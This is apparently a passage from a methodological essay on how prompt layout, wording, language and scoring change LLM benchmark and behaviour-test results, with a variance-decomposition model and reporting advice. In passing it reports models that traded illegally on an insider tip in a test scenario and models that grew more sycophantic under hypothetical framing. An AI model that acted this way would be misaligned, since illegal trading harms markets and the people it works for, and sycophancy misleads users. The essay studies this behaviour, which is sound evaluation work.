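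Testing every possible layout in full would cost too much, so a method called FormatSpread searches for the best and worst layouts by testing them on small batches of questions. After each batch, it updates its estimate of the layout's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. To find the best layout, it draws a plausible accuracy for every layout from these estimates, runs the next batch on the layout with the highest draw, and repeats. It spends half its budget on this search and the other half on finding the worst layout. With GPT-3.5, it searched 320 layouts per task for an average of under $10 a task, and found a median accuracy gap of 6.4 points between the best and worst layouts.

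Spreads are hard to compare across studies because they tend to grow with the number of layouts tried, while the standard deviation does not. If accuracy follows a bell curve across layouts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected spread is about 6 points with two layouts, 15 with ten and 25 with a hundred.

Layout also affected whether Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B scored higher. In 14% of cases where one model led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under another. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so two researchers using different layouts could have reached opposite conclusions, each with apparently solid evidence.

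*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one format would suit several GPT models by writing the same prompts in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. On the MMLU exam questions, JSON was the best format for GPT-3.5 Turbo (59.7%, against 50.0% for Markdown) and the worst for a GPT-4 model (73.9%, against 81.2% for Markdown). The ranking of the formats reversed between the two models, but the GPT-4 model's lowest score was still higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's highest.

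For each model, they also identified the set of formats that performed about as well as its best one. They measured the overlap between two models' sets by dividing the number of formats in both by the number in at least one. The overlap was often below 0.2 between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series, but above 0.7 between closely related versions.

### Newer models and fuller instructions

Changing a prompt's layout affects larger and more recent models much less. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 with two small models on ten tasks. The average spread in scores across layouts was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3, but 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. On some tasks, the spread for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points.

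They also tested five ways to reduce sensitivity in eight small models. Batch calibration was the most successful. It estimates a model's bias towards each answer across a batch of questions and subtracts it, which significantly reduced the spread in six models. Training on examples in varied layouts significantly reduced the spread in only one.

However, batch calibration would be risky in a behaviour test. It works best when the correct answers are fairly evenly divided, and its performance fell more than that of the other methods when one answer was right 90% of the time. A model that defects in 90% of games may really prefer defection, and the correction would partly remove that preference from the results.

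For the two large models, Seleznyov and colleagues instead took a majority vote over answers given under different layouts. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, but voting distorts rates. If a model cooperates 60% of the time under each of five layouts, and its choices are independent, the majority vote is to cooperate 68% of the time. Averaging the rates avoids this distortion, so it is better for measuring behaviour.

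*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5. The models classified messages that people had written in economic experiments, for example by deciding whether a message contained a promise. The researchers gave them either one-line descriptions of the categories or the full instructions written for human coders, in five layouts. With the full instructions, changing the layout significantly affected GPT-5.4 in only one of 12 comparisons. With the short descriptions, it significantly affected the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in six of 12, improving accuracy in four and lowering it in two.

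Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to layout is mostly a problem of small models and incomplete instructions. That is encouraging for tests with a clear task, but many behaviour tests leave the instructions incomplete on purpose. A prompt that specifies how to weigh profit against the law would probably give stable results, but it would mainly measure whether the model follows instructions and would not show how the model behaves without that guidance.

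High scores can also make a model look stable. Xie, Liang and colleagues found in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* that higher average performance went with lower variance across 132,000 prompt variants. Part of such a pattern is expected, because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to vary. For the same reason, a model that almost never misbehaves will look insensitive to wording.

### When the scoring causes the sensitivity

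Some researchers argue that the models were never as sensitive as early measurements suggested. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options or searched the response for an answer in a set form. In the other method, another language model judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

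On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points with conventional scoring to 0.5 with the judge. The model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the four open-weight models. A correlation of 1 means the models have the same order under both templates, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

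| Questions | Conventional scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Conventional scoring can also be reliable when it recognises equivalent answers. On maths problems, a program that simplified expressions before comparing them gave a correlation of 0.96 across all seven models, the same as the judge's.

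These results show that scoring can create much of the apparent sensitivity, but the two methods differ in more than scoring. The judge reads a written response, whereas the conventional method for these multiple-choice questions only compares the probabilities of the options. Some written responses probably contained an explanation before the answer, so the judge condition may also have let the models reason first.

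Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. When human annotators checked 50 GPQA questions, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates on only 52% of them. Across six sets of questions, this was true of 73%. The changes on the remaining questions went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found a similar problem in a behaviour test. Pairs of agents divided two goods in free conversation, and a parser checked for agreement. An early run recorded agreement in 70% of trials for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 93.3% for Llama 4 Scout. After the researchers fixed the parser and reran the test, Llama 3.1's rate was 90%. They then read the three remaining failures, two of which were real agreements. In one of those two, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line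 as the terms instead of on its own line.

Llama 3.1's corrected rate is 29 of 30, or about 97%, which eliminates its 23-point deficit to Llama 4 Scout. However, the researchers audited only Llama 3.1's failures, and Llama 4 Scout's two failures might also have been parsing errors, so the corrected rate doesn't show that Llama 3.1 is ahead.

### Rewording tests of misconduct

When a small change of wording leaves the required output the same, scoring errors are less likely to explain a difference in results. Researchers tested such changes with the insider-trading scenario from the previous section. They made 36 versions by changing names, punctuation, sentence structure or the whole text, and ran each version 300 times on seven models.

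Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B often traded, and three of these four went from 0% in one version to between 70% and 88% in another. Even the name of the fictional company affected the results. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 43% of runs at Meridian Partners, 53% at Granite Capital, 77% at WhiteStone and 88% at Phoenix Asset Management. The gap between the highest and lowest of these rates is 45 points, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 points with four groups of 300 runs.

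Changes to the wording generally had larger effects than changes to names or punctuation, but some rewordings slightly changed the meaning. In one rewrite, a merger became an acquisition due the next day, and the tip predicted that the stock would "jump significantly" instead of "skyrocket". A model could reasonably respond differently to these two versions. A company's name should not matter, so the results for names are clearer evidence of arbitrary behaviour.

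All four models that traded did so more often under the original published wording than on average across the versions. They may have learned from published discussions of the scenario, or the original text may contain cues that the rewrites removed. The selection of scenarios described in the previous section could also contribute to the difference.

For these four models, the violation rate under one wording is a poor predictor of the rate under another. Nobody has shown whether the effect of a scratchpad carries over between wordings any better. A researcher could test this by running each wording with and without the scratchpad.

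A broader five-day project produced much less clear results. Researchers made 26 variations of prompts from tests of honesty, sycophancy and willingness to persuade people of harmful or dubious claims, changing features such as formatting, typing errors, tone and framing, and tested 14 models. Larger models were not consistently more stable, and deeper changes did not consistently have larger effects, although the researchers had expected both.

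The project was too small to rule those patterns out. The honesty and persuasion tests each used two basic prompts, with 20 repeats of the original and four of each variation per prompt, so each variation gave only eight yes-or-no results per model. If the true rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error for a change from the original is about 38 percentage points.

Presenting a situation as hypothetical had a more consistent effect. It made models more sycophantic, especially less capable ones. However, the link with capability came largely from a few weak Llama models, and the researchers picked out this result after looking at many combinations of test and variation.

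### Is a reworded dilemma still the same game?

Researchers can reword a game with stated payoffs without changing the incentives. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma under three framings of the same payoffs, called canonical, moralised and risk. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives examples of the first two. In the canonical prompt, the options are "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the moralised prompt, they are to cooperate fairly with the other person or to exploit them for personal gain. Both prompts instruct the model to maximise its total points.

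These prompts pose the same problem for a player who cares only about points, but not for one who also cares about fairness. If a model cooperates more under the moralised prompt, it may just be responding to the moral information. The canonical prompt also names the prisoner's dilemma, while the moralised one does not, so a difference in cooperation could come from the model recognising the game. Researchers could separate these explanations with a third prompt that uses neutral labels and doesn't name the game.

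*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method to test whether a model responds to the stated payoffs or relies on assumptions about the game. In the standard version, each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. The flipped version swaps those last two outcomes, so a lone defector serves five years and the cooperator goes free.

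Cooperation is then better whatever the other player does, giving one year instead of five if the other cooperates and none instead of three if the other defects. A model that minimises its own prison time should therefore switch from defection to cooperation, at least in a single round. If it keeps defecting, it is probably responding to the familiar game and not to the rules in the prompt. Without this check, a model that ignores the payoffs could appear very stable, because its cooperation rate would stay the same under every wording, including those where it should change.

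A suggested answer can change behaviour. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested pre-filled default values in two social dilemmas. Models followed the default more when the prompt worded it as an instruction than when it worded it as a permitted choice. This wording affected the size of the shift more than the choice of model did. An example value in a JSON template might also act as a default, so researchers should avoid templates that show only one of the permitted actions.

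### Changing the language of bargaining

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all several generations old, on three games from NegotiationArena in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. Every ordered pair of different models played each game 30 times per language, for 4,320 planned games. The rules stayed in English, and the agents could give only short rationales.

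In the ultimatum game, the players bargained over how to split 100 units.

| Language | Proposals accepted | Average opening offer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 |

The lower acceptance rates in Gujarati and Punjabi were statistically significant, as were the lower opening offers in Punjabi. But agents in the three languages other than English also received a line that the English agents did not: "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." This line draws attention to bargaining and may make agents tougher in any language. A control that told the English agents to bargain only in English would separate its effect from the effect of language.

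Sinha and colleagues repeated the game with two rewordings of this line and with a version written in the target language. The main pattern remained, with lower acceptance in Gujarati and Punjabi and the lowest offers in Punjabi. The share of decided Punjabi games in which the proposer ended with more than the other player was less stable, at 71% under one rewording and 52% to 57% under the other versions. The exact words of the line therefore hardly affect the main pattern, but these repetitions don't show what would happen without it.

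The finding that these languages make agreement less likely did not hold in the other games. When agents traded two resources, about 90% to 92% of proposals succeeded in every language, but they exchanged an average of 16.1 units in English and 18.6 to 18.8 in the other languages. Final payoffs hardly differed between languages.

In the buying and selling game, the acceptance rate was slightly lower in English (97.1%) than in Punjabi (99.4%). However, these rates cover only 350 English games and 308 Punjabi games of the 360 planned in each language. If all the missing games had ended without a deal, English would have the higher rate, at 94.4% compared with 85.0% for Punjabi. The games may be missing for reasons unrelated to bargaining, but the published rates are not enough to determine which language produced more deals.

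### A negotiation benchmark without negotiation

A result can also replicate without supporting its original interpretation. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) introduced LLM-Deliberation, a benchmark in which several agents with different interests negotiate over a project. GPT-4 did better than the open-weight models of the time. The benchmark was supposed to measure the skills needed to negotiate successfully, including communication.

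*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) found that larger models still outperformed most smaller ones, with GPT-4o mini as an exception (OpenAI has not disclosed its size). But a baseline with no communication between agents performed equally well. The ranking mostly carried over to newer models, but the claim that it reflected negotiating skill was not supported. Testing more models or wordings would not have revealed this, because the problem was that the task did not require agents to communicate.

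### Splitting the variation in a score

When every model runs every prompt several times, researchers can divide the variance of the results into four parts:

total variance = σ²(model) + σ²(prompt) + σ²(model × prompt) + σ²(run)

The model part comes from average differences between models, and the prompt part comes from wordings that raise or lower the rate for every model. The model-by-prompt part comes from wordings that affect some models differently from others, and the run part is the variation between repeated runs of one model on one prompt.

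Suppose Model A cooperates 80% of the time under one wording and 60% under another, while Model B cooperates 60% of the time under both. The overall average is 65%. Model A and the first wording each average 70%, which is 5 points higher. Adding these two effects to the overall average predicts 75% for Model A under the first wording. The actual rate is 80%, and the remaining 5 points are the model-by-prompt part.

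If the prompt part is large, rates do not carry over to other prompts, but the ranking of models can still hold because all the models' rates shift together. If the model-by-prompt part is large, the ranking may change too. To learn whether the direction of an effect carries over, researchers need to calculate the effect separately for each prompt, as described earlier.

For a worked example, suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for prompts and 8 points for the model-by-prompt part, and that the model cooperates about 60% of the time. One yes-or-no run then has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 2,400 in squared percentage points. By the formula given earlier for several runs of several prompts, *P* prompts and *K* runs of each give one model's rate a standard error of

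√[ (100 + 64)/*P* + 2,400/(*P* × *K*) ]

When two models use the same prompts, the shared prompt effect cancels out of the difference between them, whose standard error is

√[ 2 × (64/*P* + 2,400/(*P* × *K*)) ]

| Design | Runs per model | Standard error of one model's rate | Standard error of the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 runs | 100 | 13.7 points | 13.3 points |
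| 1 prompt, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 12.9 points | 11.5 points |
| 1 prompt, 10,000 runs | 10,000 | 12.8 points | 11.3 points |
| 10 prompts, 10 runs each | 100 | 6.4 points | 7.8 points |
| 10 prompts, 100 runs each | 1,000 | 4.3 points | 4.2 points |

Ten thousand runs of one prompt give a less precise estimate than ten runs of each of ten prompts, because with one prompt the standard error of the rate cannot fall below √164, or 12.8 points. The formulas assume that the prompts are a random sample of those the researcher wants to generalise to. But ten paraphrases of one sentence may all share a feature that other descriptions of the game lack.

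Çelebi and Penczynski split the variance in this way for their classification tasks. When models identified promises, the choice of model accounted for 98% of the variance the study's design could explain. In one task on strategic thinking, the level of detail in the classification instructions accounted for 58%. With one-line category descriptions, GPT-5.4 scored 47.4% on that task and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B scored 53.1%. With the full instructions, they scored 81.3% and 70.8%.

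These shares depend on which models and prompts the researchers included. Adding a very weak model would raise the model's share, and removing the shortest instructions would lower the prompt's share. A finding that wording matters more than the model, or the reverse, therefore applies to the particular models and prompts tested.

### What others need in order to judge transfer

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of results across plausible layouts instead of one score. For behaviour tests, a range is more useful alongside the results for each wording, because ranges alone don't show whether the models ranked in the same order under every wording or whether reasoning had the same effect.

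| What to disclose | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| The full prompts, including system prompts, examples, labels and field order | Whether a variant changed the meaning, the reasoning or only the layout |
| How the researchers wrote and selected the variants, and how many they discarded | Whether they kept the wordings that produced the behaviour |
| The exact model version, dates, temperature, reasoning setting and output limit | Whether a later test used the same model under the same conditions |
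| Results for every combination of model, prompt and condition | Which kinds of transfer hold, and how large each part of the variance is |
| The planned, completed, unreadable and excluded runs in each condition | Whether missing runs could reverse the result |
| The parser, the fallback rule and the saved transcripts | Whether a difference comes from scoring |

The records also need to link each transcript to the settings that produced it. Albayaydh and Zhao recovered two agreements that their parser had missed, but could not calculate the agreements' efficiency because they had not recorded which version of the task each trial used.

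If researchers publish every prompt, developers may include the prompts in the training data of later models. The researchers who reworded the insider-trading scenario withheld their variants for this reason and offered them on request. Researchers can also publish some wordings and keep comparable ones private for later tests. If a new model behaves well only on the published wordings, that may be because they were in its training data.
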